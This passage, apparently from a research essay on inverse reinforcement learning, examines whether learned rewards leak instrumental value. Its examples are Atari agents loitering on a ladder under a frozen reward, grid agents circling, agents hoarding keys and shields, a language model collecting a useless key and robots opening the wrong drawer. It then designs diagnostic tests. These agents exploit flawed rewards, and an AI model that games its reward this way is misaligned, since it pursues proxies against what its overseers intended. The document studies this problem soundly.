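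The ant and maze studies report total scores and a few descriptions of behaviour, but not how much time the retrained agents spent in each place. In the maze, Qureshi and colleagues report that agents trained on AIRL's state-action reward averaged −19.3 over five trials, against −5.0 for the true reward. The standard deviation was only 2.0, so the five agents probably failed in similar ways. They may have pressed against the wall where the gap used to be, as they would if the reward had stored the advantage of each action. They may also have stopped at a spot on the old route that the reward overvalued, or wandered through parts of the maze that the expert never visited. Only the first two behaviours would suggest a leak, and a total score cannot distinguish them from wandering.

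## Have retrained agents been seen loitering or hoarding?

Researchers have seen agents wait at the top of a ladder, pace along a garden path and collect keys they had no use for, but none of these experiments was a full retraining test of an IRL reward. The closest experiment froze learned rewards and trained new agents on them, but in the same environment. The least similar experiments didn't use a recovered reward.

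### Frozen rewards in Atari games

The closest experiment is in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), which trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. Each agent began by imitating recordings of an expert player. A neural network then learned a reward from comparisons between pairs of clips, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long. The network took only the screen as input, not the agent's action, so its output was close to a state-only reward. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's real score. In each of 500 cycles, the agent trained on the learned reward for 100,000 steps, the program compared new clips, and the network updated.

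To check the finished rewards, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward network from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents had a fully trained reward from their first step, yet in no game did they do significantly better than the original agents. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the original method had averaged about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points. Ibarz and colleagues chart the new agents' scores without giving figures, but they also plot one training run for each of these three games. In each run, the learned reward that the agent collected rose while its game score collapsed. The new agents had become good at collecting a reward that no longer matched the score.

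The team published videos of these failures, and Marklund and colleagues describe two of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward, when it should have jumped up and caught him. It sometimes jumped, but missed.

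The agent on the ladder was loitering in the full sense, because the top rung is useful only as a way to the key. But the agent was relearning the same game, so this was not a retraining test. If a leak kept the agent on the ladder, the leak was large enough to change the best behaviour in the original game. At the discount factor of 0.99 that these agents used, a small reward for waiting can be enough to do that.

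The original agents trained on rewards from the same network without getting stuck for long. Their reward changed every 100,000 steps, and once an agent began to exploit a mistake, the new comparisons included clips of the exploit and the network learned to score them lower. The new agents trained on a single fixed reward for 500 times that interval. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback.

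### What put reward on the ladder?

Marklund and colleagues offer the ladder as an example of a reward that includes value. That describes the outcome well, but the mechanism they analyse, in which a person prefers a clip because of what they expect to happen after it, probably wasn't the cause. Ibarz and colleagues had only one run per game with human labels, so a program presumably labelled the clips in the "best run" whose learned reward they froze. The program compared the scores within clips and did not account for what would happen afterwards.

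Ibarz and colleagues found that their networks matched the true reward well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and they say an agent can exploit badly timed rewards in some games. The training method makes timing errors likely because it uses only the total reward of each 25-step clip. Suppose the player always reaches the key two steps after a certain point on the ladder. Of the 25 possible clips that include that point, 23 also include the key. Only clips that begin or end between the two moments can show which one earned the points, so a network that puts the reward two steps early will still predict nearly all the comparisons correctly. An agent that passes the point once on its way to the key collects the reward once, as intended, but one that stands there for 25 steps collects it 25 times.

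The demonstrations may have contributed too. In one version of the method, a program paired clips of the agent's first games, played after it had learned only to imitate the expert, with random clips of the expert. The program automatically marked the expert's clip as better, whatever the score in either. If the expert reached the ladder more often than the agent did, these labels would favour screens that show the player there. Ibarz and colleagues used this version when they compared the program-trained rewards with the true ones, and they note that it is closely related to GAIL, the adversarial imitation method. This part of their experiment is the most like IRL, and it could produce a leak in much the same way.

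Either mechanism would make the reward on the ladder a leak in the broad sense. But nobody has published a map of the learned reward in that room or run the experiment without the automatic labels, so the cause remains a guess. All three games that failed are also hard to explore, and two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, award points so rarely that most pairs of clips contain none and provide little information. The networks may have had many other flaws that were less visible than the ladder.

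Marklund and colleagues' explanation of why agents benefit from waiting also needs a correction. They write that completing the level ends the game, so the agent can never return to the goal. But Ibarz and colleagues had removed the boundaries between games, so their agents experienced one continuous episode with a penalty at the end of each game. An agent that finished could have started again and returned to the key, although this would have been slow and incurred the penalty. This case is therefore closer to the endless three-state task than to the corridor.

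The Private Eye case is less clear. Marklund and colleagues think the network rewarded almost catching the suspect, which they treat as separate from confusing reward with value. A near miss looks much like a catch on screen, so a network might reward it even if near misses never led to catches.

The same study contains a better example of people rewarding a means, though without a frozen reward. When human contractors compared clips of Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The instructions had told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. The resulting agents sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave them an easy hit. Hitting the ball is useful only for winning points, but the agents gave up points to hit it more often.

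### Circling in small grids

In the grid experiments described earlier, Knox and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed learned function in an unchanged environment. They learned the function, an approximate advantage, from simulated preferences and then used it as a reward. The grids were at most five tiles by two, and the researchers could calculate the best policy for each learned reward, so poor training can't explain the failures.

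In 60 of the 90 grids, the right behaviour was to reach an exit, and an agent went wrong if it instead circled a loop with a positive total under the learned function. In the other 30 grids, every step earned a point, so the right behaviour was to keep going, and an agent went wrong by heading for an exit, which it did if every loop had a negative total under the learned function. The 75 runs in which using the function as a reward made a difference include both types of error, so not all of them are cases of loitering.

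Agents that never finish can score extremely badly. In a related experiment on larger grids, Knox and colleagues used a scale on which 1 is the best possible score and 0 is the score for moving randomly. Some policies that never finished would have scored −1,000 or −10,000, so the researchers counted them as −1 to keep them from dominating the average.

This circling is weaker evidence of leaked value than it looks. When the researchers shifted the learned function so that the best action in every state scored exactly 0, the difference between treating it as a reward and taking the highest-scoring action disappeared in all 90 grids. The difference had come from small errors in the level of the function. An agent circles wherever those errors add up to a positive total, which may be far from anything useful. The published results give the agents' returns and the total reward of the best loop,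 but not the tiles on which the agents circled.

### Dogs on a garden path

People also create loops with net positive reward when they give rewards directly. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs in a nine-tile yard to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. On each trial a dog took one scripted step, and the person responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

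The researchers then added up the responses around a six-step loop, with three steps along the path, two through the garden and one back to the start. A dog that walked it would have received +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave feedback that made the loop's total positive. The participants seemed to know how a dog would judge such a mix of feedback, since 92 per cent said that it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

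The people fell mostly into two groups of 17. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. This resembles an advantage function, except that a true advantage function gives 0 for the best action, while these people gave praise. That small difference is enough to let an agent collect reward by going in a loop. The other group tended to reward any step on the path, including steps away from the house. This is much like attaching a bonus to a place, and a dog could collect reward by pacing back and forth.

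In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They gave less praise as the dog improved, but when it walked the loop on the last day, 24 still gave it a net reward, and the average was +0.67. The dog's moves were again scripted, so the two experiments measured only what rewards people give, and how an agent would respond to those rewards is a prediction.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested that prediction in 2019 with simulated dogs that actually learned, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. In one experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learning programs. Four of the programs tried to maximise the feedback, and two treated it as a signal about which action was correct. Training lasted ten simulated days of at most ten steps each, although the house was only four steps away.

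By the last days, all six programs kept to the path about equally well, but people managed to teach the whole task only to the two that treated feedback as a signal. The other four, the maximisers, collected praise on the path and did not reliably go into the house. The researchers recorded which moves the dogs made from each tile, so we can see the loitering directly rather than infer it from a low score.

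The rewards in this experiment were not frozen, so the participants could have stopped the loitering by praising the dog less, but they cut their praise for the maximisers no more than for the other programs. Continual feedback did fix the exploits in the Atari experiments, but there the feedback usually came from a program with access to the score, which made thousands of comparisons. Continual feedback from a person may not help if the person keeps rewarding the means.

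The same paper includes simulations with fixed feedback, which are closer to a frozen reward. When the simulated teacher punished backward steps and gave its large reward only at the house, all the programs learned the task. When it praised every correct step, the feedback worked mainly for the two signal-reading programs. Among the maximisers, one that learned by trial and error and started with no expectation of reward did noticeably better than the rest, because it explored less. A limited agent can therefore pass a test that a better agent would fail, because the limited one never finds the rewarding loop.

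None of this involved an IRL method. But if an experimenter took such feedback at face value and fitted a reward function to it, the function would reward walking on the path.

### Surplus keys and shields

The best-known cases of hoarding come from policy transfer, which involves no retraining. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues built a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent collects keys and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

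The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests. Collecting surplus keys gained no reward and delayed the reward from opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to gather as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which works well when keys are scarce.

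Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, report a similar result with shields. Their agent moved around a grid in which collecting an apple gave a reward of 1 and being caught by a monster gave a reward of -1. Shields gave no reward, but a monster that ran into a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. When the researchers let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even when that meant collecting fewer apples.

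The agent still ate some apples, so it was not fixated on shields. Its behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough for the monsters to run out, behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200. Once the monsters had gone, both agents picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

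A language model can show a milder attraction to keys without any training on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid drawn as text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 per cent went towards the key.

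The 75 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about 3 per cent of the model's moves in these grids were suboptimal, and a random wrong move would often have brought it nearer to the key anyway. In a third layout, which had two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. That suggests a real preference, though Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the model took the same route in matching grids without a key.

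| Study | What the agent trained on | What changed afterwards | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | a frozen reward learned from comparisons of clips | nothing | stayed at the top of a ladder |
| Knox and colleagues | a fixed approximate advantage | nothing | circled for ever in some grids |
| Ho and colleagues, 2019 | live feedback from people | nothing | stayed on the path outside the house |
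| Langosco and colleagues | the true reward | keys came to outnumber chests | collected surplus keys |
| Shah and colleagues | the true reward | episodes became longer | collected shields after the monsters had gone |
| Arghal and colleagues | no training on the task | the researchers removed the door | picked up a useless key in 17% of runs |

### Why a hoarding policy does not show a leak

The agents that collected surplus keys and shields had trained on the true reward function, which gave no reward for either item, so no instrumental value had leaked into it. The fault was in the policy. In training, picking up every key had worked as well as a more careful rule would have, and the agent kept doing it when the mazes changed.

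Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by the agent's score on the reward it was trained on. An agent that hoards out of bad habit scores poorly on that reward, but if the reward itself is wrong, an agent can hoard and still score highly. The Atari agents belong in the second group because their learned reward rose as their game scores fell.

Further training on the true reward in mazes full of keys gives a habitual hoarder a reason to stop, since each detour delays the next chest. But if the reward for keys is high enough, more training in those mazes will make the agent hoard more thoroughly. The retraining test relies on this difference. It discards the old policy and its habits, so hoarding by the new agent is more likely to come from the reward.

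In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that a correct reward is not enough to prevent such habits when the situations that expose them are rare in training. For example, suppose the total reward in any maze lies between 0 and 1, and one training maze in 200 has surplus keys. A policy that plays perfectly except for hoarding in those mazes loses at most 0.005 on average. Real training stops slightly short of the best possible policy, and if it stops within 0.005 of it, this policy is an acceptable result. If the same agent is then placed where nearly every maze has surplus keys, it loses reward by hoarding nearly every time.

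Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that keeps choosing the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In their grid-world experiments, methods of this type were more resistant to the problem than training on randomly drawn situations, though they did not always prevent it. As the researchers acknowledge, the approach assumes that the reward is reliable in the situations the adversary picks. A leak would break that assumption. If the reward for surplus keys were high enough, hoarding would count as the best possible play, and the adversary would find no shortfall.

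A transferred policy may not pursue what the agent's own value estimates favour. Langosco and colleagues showed this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs to the right to reach a coin. The training algorithm has two parts, a policy that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An observer would therefore have inferred a different goal from the agent's behaviour than from the critic's estimates.

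These experiments are still useful for designing a retraining test because they show where means and ends are easy to confuse. In mazes with few keys, an expert picks up every key it can and opens a chest with each one. A reward for keys and a reward for chests can both explain much of that behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues compare their agents' mistake to this ambiguity in IRL. But their agents learned the wrong habit from the true reward, so the mistake isn't evidence about which reward an IRL method would infer. To find out, an experimenter would have to run the retraining test on a reward inferred from those mazes and count the keys the new agent collects where keys are plentiful.

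## What else could make the retrained agent fail, and can the causes be told apart?

Suppose the retrained walker enters the doorway and stays there. A leak would explain this, but so would gaps in the data, poor training, a reward that cannot record the past, or an expert who likes standing in doorways. A simple extra check exposes some of these causes, but others would produce the same behavior as a leak in every house the experimenter built.

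### Rewards learned from too little data

The cheapest check is relearning. If a fresh agent also fails in the original environment, the new floor plan is not to blame.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran this check in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used. They trained new agents on each reward, both with the wall in its original place and with it moved, and averaged the agents' scores under the true reward over nine runs. They built one of the rewards, called Mirage, by hand. It matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

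| Reward | Policy trained alongside the reward, original maze | Fresh agent, original maze | Fresh agent, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | none | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | none | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The state-action reward did just as badly with the wall in its original place, so its low score in the last column doesn't show that it had stored the old way round the wall. An experimenter also couldn't use the scores to tell this reward from Mirage, whose only fault is at a single spot that the expert never used.

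Fu and colleagues' agents walked back to the old path, so their learned reward had probably stored it. Two implementations of the same method can also fail for different reasons. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) used *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks, and found that one version of AIRL nearly matched the expert at following a curve, while another did worse than random.

Failure at relearning doesn't rule out a leak, because a large leak can also ruin behaviour in the original environment, as one may have done on the Atari ladder. An experimenter can look for a data problem directly by varying the data. In the HalfCheetah experiment described earlier, McKinney and colleagues raised the first agent's training budget from 1 million to 8 million steps, which led to worse fresh agents. They kept the number of comparisons at 2,000, learned ten rewards at each budget, and trained five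 fresh agents on each reward.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the fresh agents got worse because the reward had little information about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. Nearly all the clips at 8 million steps showed good running, while those at 1 million steps covered bad, middling and good runs. They did not see the same decline in a ten-by-ten grid.

They also built a world much like the two-room house, a grid of 20 by 20 tiles with a wall across the middle and a gap two tiles wide. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent spent most of its time there, so it collected little data on the outer room. With a single reward network, some fresh agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The network had assigned high rewards by accident to places it had little data on.

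Averaging five networks, each trained on its own resampled copy of the data, removed these failures. The networks gave similar outputs where data were plentiful, but their accidental peaks fell in different places and mostly averaged out. Over 20 runs, every fresh agent trained on the average did at least as well as the first agent, which was trained alongside that average. The first agent's performance hardly changed, so the improvement would not have been noticeable from that agent alone.

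To tell an accidental reward peak at the doorway from a leak, the experimenter can repeat the inference several times from different random starting points and train a new walker on each reward. An accidental peak should usually appear in a different place each time, whereas a leak should keep appearing at the doorway because the expert's behaviour causes it.

The control is weaker if the expert had no choice about how to cross the doorway. The demonstrations then don't constrain the doorway's reward, so each network's estimate of it depends on how that network generalizes. If the estimates differ, averaging shrinks the bonus whatever its origin. If the networks all tend to overestimate the reward, the bonus recurs in every network and looks like a leak.

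Training the new agent for longer can also uncover errors in the reward, as in the glucose-monitoring task described earlier. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* suggests training new agents for only as many steps as the repair process used. That is sensible if the goal is a working controller, but a test of the reward should run for longer, since a short run may end before the agent finds the fault.

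### Features that accompanied the goal

A reward can also depend on something that was always present at the goal but had nothing to do with the goal's value. If a lamp stood beside the chair in the original house, the recovered reward might be higher near the lamp. The walker would then stay in the doorway if somebody moved the lamp there.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found an error of this kind in a small grid world. A goal block appeared in one of two corners, and the agent received a reward of 1 for covering it. They trained a network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each step. The correct rule is to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second.

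Michaud and colleagues then computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly the network's output responds to each pixel. The output depended almost entirely on the second image. This suggested that the network had learned a simpler rule, which gives 1 if no goal block is visible after the step and 0 otherwise. The two rules agree throughout training because the agent covers the block when it reaches it. They confirmed the simpler rule by erasing the block from the images, which made the network give a reward close to 1 although the agent had not reached the goal.

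Next, Michaud and colleagues changed the goals by putting goal blocks in both corners at once. Covering one block now left the other visible, so the learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. These values were wrong, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because the learned reward was still higher at a goal than elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues then imagined a case where such an agent would fail, in which touching a certain object removes every goal block. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and get no true reward.

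A saliency map can show what a reward depends on, but not whether a retrained agent will fail. To find that out, the experimenter has to change the suspect feature and keep everything else the same.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with robots. They fine-tuned policies on frozen rewards from vision models, which score a video of the robot against an instruction such as opening the middle drawer. With one model, Robometer, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. The same training on the simulator's own record of success raised the two figures by 13.9 and 1.6 points, respectively.

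They then scored each run again on video altered to show every object not named in the instruction in its starting position. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 24.2 per cent of trials after training on the original Robometer reward and 10.8 per cent after training on the reward from the altered video. This was not a retraining test, because the policies were already partly trained and the environment stayed the same. The fault wasn't a leak either, because opening the upper drawer doesn't help open the middle one, but the same editing method would work equally well on a lamp.

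Editing the image works less well on the doorway itself. If the reward drops when the experimenter paints the doorway out of the image, the reward depends on how the doorway looks. That could be because the doorway was useful, or only because the expert passed it on every walk.

A map of the recovered reward along the expert's route can help tell the causes apart. The expert visits each tile on the route once per walk, so a reward that merely reflects where the expert went should be roughly constant along it. If the whole value function has leaked, the reward should rise towards the chair, and with γ = 0.9 each increase should be about 11 per cent larger than the one before. But the chair also looks bigger in the walker's camera as the walker approaches, and a reward based on its apparent size would rise too, so the map can't distinguish a leak from a feature that grows stronger near the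 goal.

### Poor training and unfinished episodes

The retrained agent may fail because it was trained badly, even if the reward is fine. Gleave and colleagues raised this objection to the usual practice of judging a reward by the agent trained on it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the result depends on the learning algorithm, the network, the amount of computation and many other settings, and that it isn't clear which matter most.

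In a small house, the experimenter can use exact planning to find the best policy for the frozen reward without any training. The method starts with a guess at every tile's value, applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing, and derives the policy from them. McKinney and colleagues computed their fresh agents' policies exactly in the two-room grid (allowing for some randomness in the actions), so poor training can't explain the failures there.

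Robots and video games are too large for this, so the usual substitute is to train a second agent on the true reward with the same algorithm and training budget. Michaud and colleagues' results for Seaquest, an Atari game, show why this comparison is needed. Their learned reward relied on the score displayed on the screen. When they removed the display, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 540 instead of 712, but an agent trained on the true reward fell further, from 1,746 to 934. The true reward doesn't depend on the display, so the first agent's fall may not be due to the learned reward losing that feature. Chance differences between training runs may account for both falls, or the agents themselves may have used the display.

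Even this comparison isn't conclusive, because a learned reward can favour the right behaviour and still be harder to learn from than the true one. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained fresh agents on rewards from a method based on GAIL. In the original environment, the simulated ant ended up with a negative score, and three other robots stopped improving before they reached the expert's level. They suspected that the agents were stuck in local optima, where every small change in behaviour makes things worse although a large change would help.

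They tried two remedies. The first was to learn a better reward by training several discriminators on all the policy's past behaviour and occasionally restarting the policy from scratch. The second was to add potential shaping to that reward. They searched for a potential by trying random variations and favouring the ones that helped new agents learn fastest.

The second remedy, potential shaping, also helps identify why the agent failed. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so if it improves the agent, the earlier shortfall came at least partly from training. Sapora and colleagues found that shaping improved results on all four robots.

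Poor training can also turn an otherwise harmless leak into a cause of failure. Suppose the doorway has a bonus of 0.05 per step, the chair is three steps away and γ is 0.9. From the doorway, going on to the chair is worth about 0.78 and waiting forever is worth 0.5, so a perfect planner goes on. But a half-trained walker that rarely finds the chair is mostly choosing between waiting for the bonus and wandering without reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues show that limited training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, even when a better one exists, so such a walker may settle in the doorway. Exact planning would not reveal the bonus in that house, but comparing the walker with one trained on the true reward for the same time would, because the second walker would have no reason to wait.

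Agents may also linger because they stop receiving reward once they finish. If the recovered reward is correct except that it is 0.12 too high on every tile, including the chair, an agent with γ = 0.9 gains more by never sitting down. Any excess above (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.11, has this effect. Freire and colleagues tested for this with two three-state tasks. In one, every step gives a reward of 1, so the agent should keep going. In the other, every step gives a reward of −1, so it should stop at once. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random in the second, while a third had the opposite bias.

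To remove this cause, the experimenter can run every episode for the same number of steps and keep adding the constant after the walker sits down, so that it contributes the same amount to every walk's total reward. Even without that change, a constant gives the walker no reason to prefer the doorway to any other tile, so a walker that repeatedly chooses the doorway needs another explanation.

### The first key and the fifth

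In some tasks, the correct reward depends on what has already happened. Suppose there is a bell in the doorway, and the expert gets 0.2 for standing there the first time, when it rings, and nothing after that. The ring is a small end in itself, not a step towards reaching the chair, so it is correct to reward it once. But if the recovered reward's only input is the current tile, it gives 0.2 for every step in the doorway. Waiting there for ever is then worth 2, and the walker stays.

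A reward like this, which depends only on the present situation, is called Markovian. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) identifies tasks that no Markovian reward can express unless the definition of the state changes.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a similar failure in a grid with nine tomatoes. The true reward function rewards only the first visit to each tomato, which waters it. After 1,800 comparisons, a standard method of learning from preferences produced a reward function that rewarded every visit, and an agent trained on it stayed on one tomato. Better training of the reward function could prevent this mistake if the observation shows which tomatoes already have water, but otherwise the reward function would also need memory.

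The study treats the failure as a confusion between an instrumental goal, visiting a tomato, and the final goal of visiting them all, but this seems wrong. A first visit earns true reward, so it is one of the ends, and a second visit to the same tomato isn't a means to anything. The learned reward therefore counts an end too many times rather than rewarding a means. Even so, an observer would call the agent's behaviour loitering.

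The natural remedy is to add memory. A reward machine, as *Reward Machines* (2020) defines it, has a finite set of internal states, moves between them in response to certain events, and gives rewards that depend on the current state. It can't count visits without limit, but it can distinguish a first key from a fifth. The agent needs the same information, or its choices can't depend on whether the bell has already rung. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding a perfect reward machine's state to the agent's observation makes the task Markovian again.

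The experimenter could therefore add a marker for "has already been in the doorway", repeat the inference and retrain. If the walker still waits, missing memory was not the only cause. If it stops waiting, the result is ambiguous, because the marker can also hide a leak. The expert crosses the doorway once per walk, so the demonstrations contain no second visits. The inference method may attach a leaked bonus to the first visit only, in which case the walker will collect it once and go on to the chair.

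More demonstrations of the same walk would not help, since none would include a second visit. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) avoids this problem by running experiments on the system and recording the rewards, but that requires access to the true reward.

By the same reasoning, picking up a single key beside an open door is more direct evidence of a leak than hoarding keys, though it is less striking. A second key to the same lock has no instrumental value, so a walker that collects a whole heap of keys shows that its reward doesn't distinguish later keys from the first. A walker that picks up a single key beside an open door is rewarded for taking a key that is no longer useful.

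### An expert who likes the doorway, or is wrong about it

The expert may really value the doorway, perhaps for its pleasant view. In a simulated study, the experimenter can check this by training a walker on the true reward and seeing whether it stays there too. If it does, the retrained walker loses no true reward by staying and rightly passes the test.

If the expert is a person, nobody has the true reward to check against. Suppose the original house has the moving floor from the earlier corridor, so nobody can wait in the doorway. A person who enjoys the view will then take the same steps as a person who cares only about the chair. If the new walker waits in the doorway after the experimenter switches off the floor, it has succeeded if it learned from the person who enjoys the view, but failed if it learned from the person who cares only about the chair.

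Watching the person in the altered house would not settle whether they like the doorway. If they also stop there, they may like it, or they may be acting on a belief, and a record of their movements doesn't show which.

An expert's false beliefs can even create the doorway bonus. Suppose the original house has a second opening that allows an eight-step route to the chair, but the expert thinks it is locked and takes the ten-step route through the doorway. With γ = 0.9, the shorter route is worth 0.43 and the longer one 0.35. A method that assumes the expert knows the floor plan can explain the detour by putting a bonus of at least 0.171 in the doorway, which the expert reaches after seven steps. Once the floor stops moving, a bonus of only 0.081 is enough to make a new walker wait there forever.

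This reward function does give reward for a means, so it contains a leak in the broad sense. But the error comes from the method's assumption about what the expert knew, and better separation of value from reward would not correct it. An experimenter could show the expert that the second opening is unlocked, then record its behavior again. If the expert changes its route, its false belief was the cause.

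The method's model of chance can also be wrong. Freire and colleagues built a task in which a safe route reaches the goal in two steps, while a shortcut either reaches it in one step or ends in a loss of 100, with equal probability. Some older maximum entropy methods treat the lucky outcome as something the expert could have chosen, and can learn a reward that wrongly favours the shortcut.

If an expert's beliefs could be anything, its behaviour doesn't narrow down the reward. For any policy and any reward that depends only on the state, an expert would follow the policy if it believed that every other action led permanently to the state with the lowest reward, since following the policy can't do worse than that. The recorded behaviour is therefore compatible with every such reward, including a reward for being in doorways. An observer has to assume something about the expert's beliefs, and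 a false assumption may fit the record perfectly.

Nobody thinks such extreme beliefs are likely, and evidence from several houses makes many milder ones implausible too. But some of an expert's faults persist across environments. A person who is addicted to smoking and wants to stop will smoke in almost any house, and a method that treats choices as preferences will infer each time that they value smoking.

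### A combined test

One experiment can include all these controls. The original house has the one-way moving floor, the chair is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The experimenter repeats the inference several times, freezes each inferred reward, and finds the best policy for it by exact planning in four houses. In each house, the experimenter compares that policy with one planned on the true reward, where that is known.

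1. **Relearning.** The original house, unchanged.
2. **Waiting allowed.** An ordinary floor replaces the moving one, so the walker can stop in the doorway or turn back.
3. **Doorway moved.** As in house 2, but the doorway is further along the wall. The old one remains as an alcove, closed on its far side, so the walker can still stand in it.
4. **Doorway useless.** As in house 2, but the walker starts in the east room, two steps from the chair and three from the doorway.

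The alcove matters because bricking up the old doorway would hide any bonus on that tile. Houses 3 and 4 each differ from house 2 in one respect, so we can trace a new failure to its cause.

Suppose the recovered reward has a bonus of 0.2 on the doorway tile. In the original house, the walker collects it once and goes on to the chair. In house 2, waiting is worth 2 and going on is worth about 0.93, so it waits. In house 4, returning to the doorway to wait is worth 1.46 and the chair is worth only 0.81, so it returns to the doorway. The table lists the results expected from each cause.

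| Cause | Relearning | Waiting allowed | Doorway moved | Doorway useless | Does the test separate it from a leaked bonus on the doorway tile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked bonus on the doorway tile | reaches the chair | waits in the doorway | waits in the alcove | goes back and waits | – |
| Leaked bonus on any doorway | reaches the chair | waits in the doorway | waits in the new doorway | goes back and waits | yes, by moving the doorway |
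| Old advantage, stored by state and action | reaches the chair | may wait or go on | stays in or beside the alcove | reaches the chair | yes, by making the doorway useless |
| Accidental peak where data are missing | often stops at the peak | stops at the peak | stops at the peak | stops at the peak | usually, by repeating the inference |
| Lamp that stood by the chair | reaches the chair | follows the lamp | follows the lamp | follows the lamp | yes, by moving the lamp alone |
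| Reward too high on every tile | never sits down | never sits down | never sits down | never sits down | yes, since no tile is special |
| Poor training only | reaches the chair | reaches the chair | reaches the chair | reaches the chair | yes, since only trained agents fail |
| Reward without memory, first visit truly valued | reaches the chair | waits in the doorway | waits in the alcove | goes back and waits | only if the true reward is known |
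| Expert values every step in the doorway | reaches the chair | waits in the doorway | waits in the alcove | goes back and waits | only if the true reward is known |
| Expert's false belief | reaches the chair | waits in the doorway | waits in the alcove | goes back and waits | only if the expert's beliefs are known |

The last three rows match the first in every house. With a simulated expert, the experimenter can tell the causes apart by looking up the true reward and what the expert's program assumed about the floor plan. With a human expert, the experimenter can't distinguish a leaked bonus from a real liking for the doorway, a liking for the first visit that a reward without memory can't represent, or a mistake about the route.

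Two more pairs of causes can remain indistinguishable even in simulation. An accidental peak in the learned reward that falls on the doorway in every repetition produces the same behaviour as a leaked bonus there, and such a peak is possible because the agent had to cross the doorway in the original house. A leak of the whole value function can also look the same as a reward for some feature that grows stronger near the chair. In both cases the experimenter knows that the recovered reward is wrong, and where, but not why the method got it wrong.

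Gleave and colleagues' maze study comes closest to this design. It included relearning, a changed layout and agents trained on the true reward, but its only measure of the agents' performance was their total scores.

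## What does a pass show, and can environments be chosen to make the test decisive?

If a retrained agent scores as well as one trained on the true reward, the recovered reward works in that environment, but it may fail in another. In the two-room house described earlier, a doorway bonus of 0.05 per step does no harm until a new wall lengthens the route to the chair. An experimenter who tried only the original layout would have passed a faulty reward. A pass is good evidence only if a wrong reward would probably have failed in the same environment.

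### A reversed reward that passes twice

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The recovered reward is the negative of the true reward, so it is −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and both expert and agent earn a bonus for keeping their actions varied.

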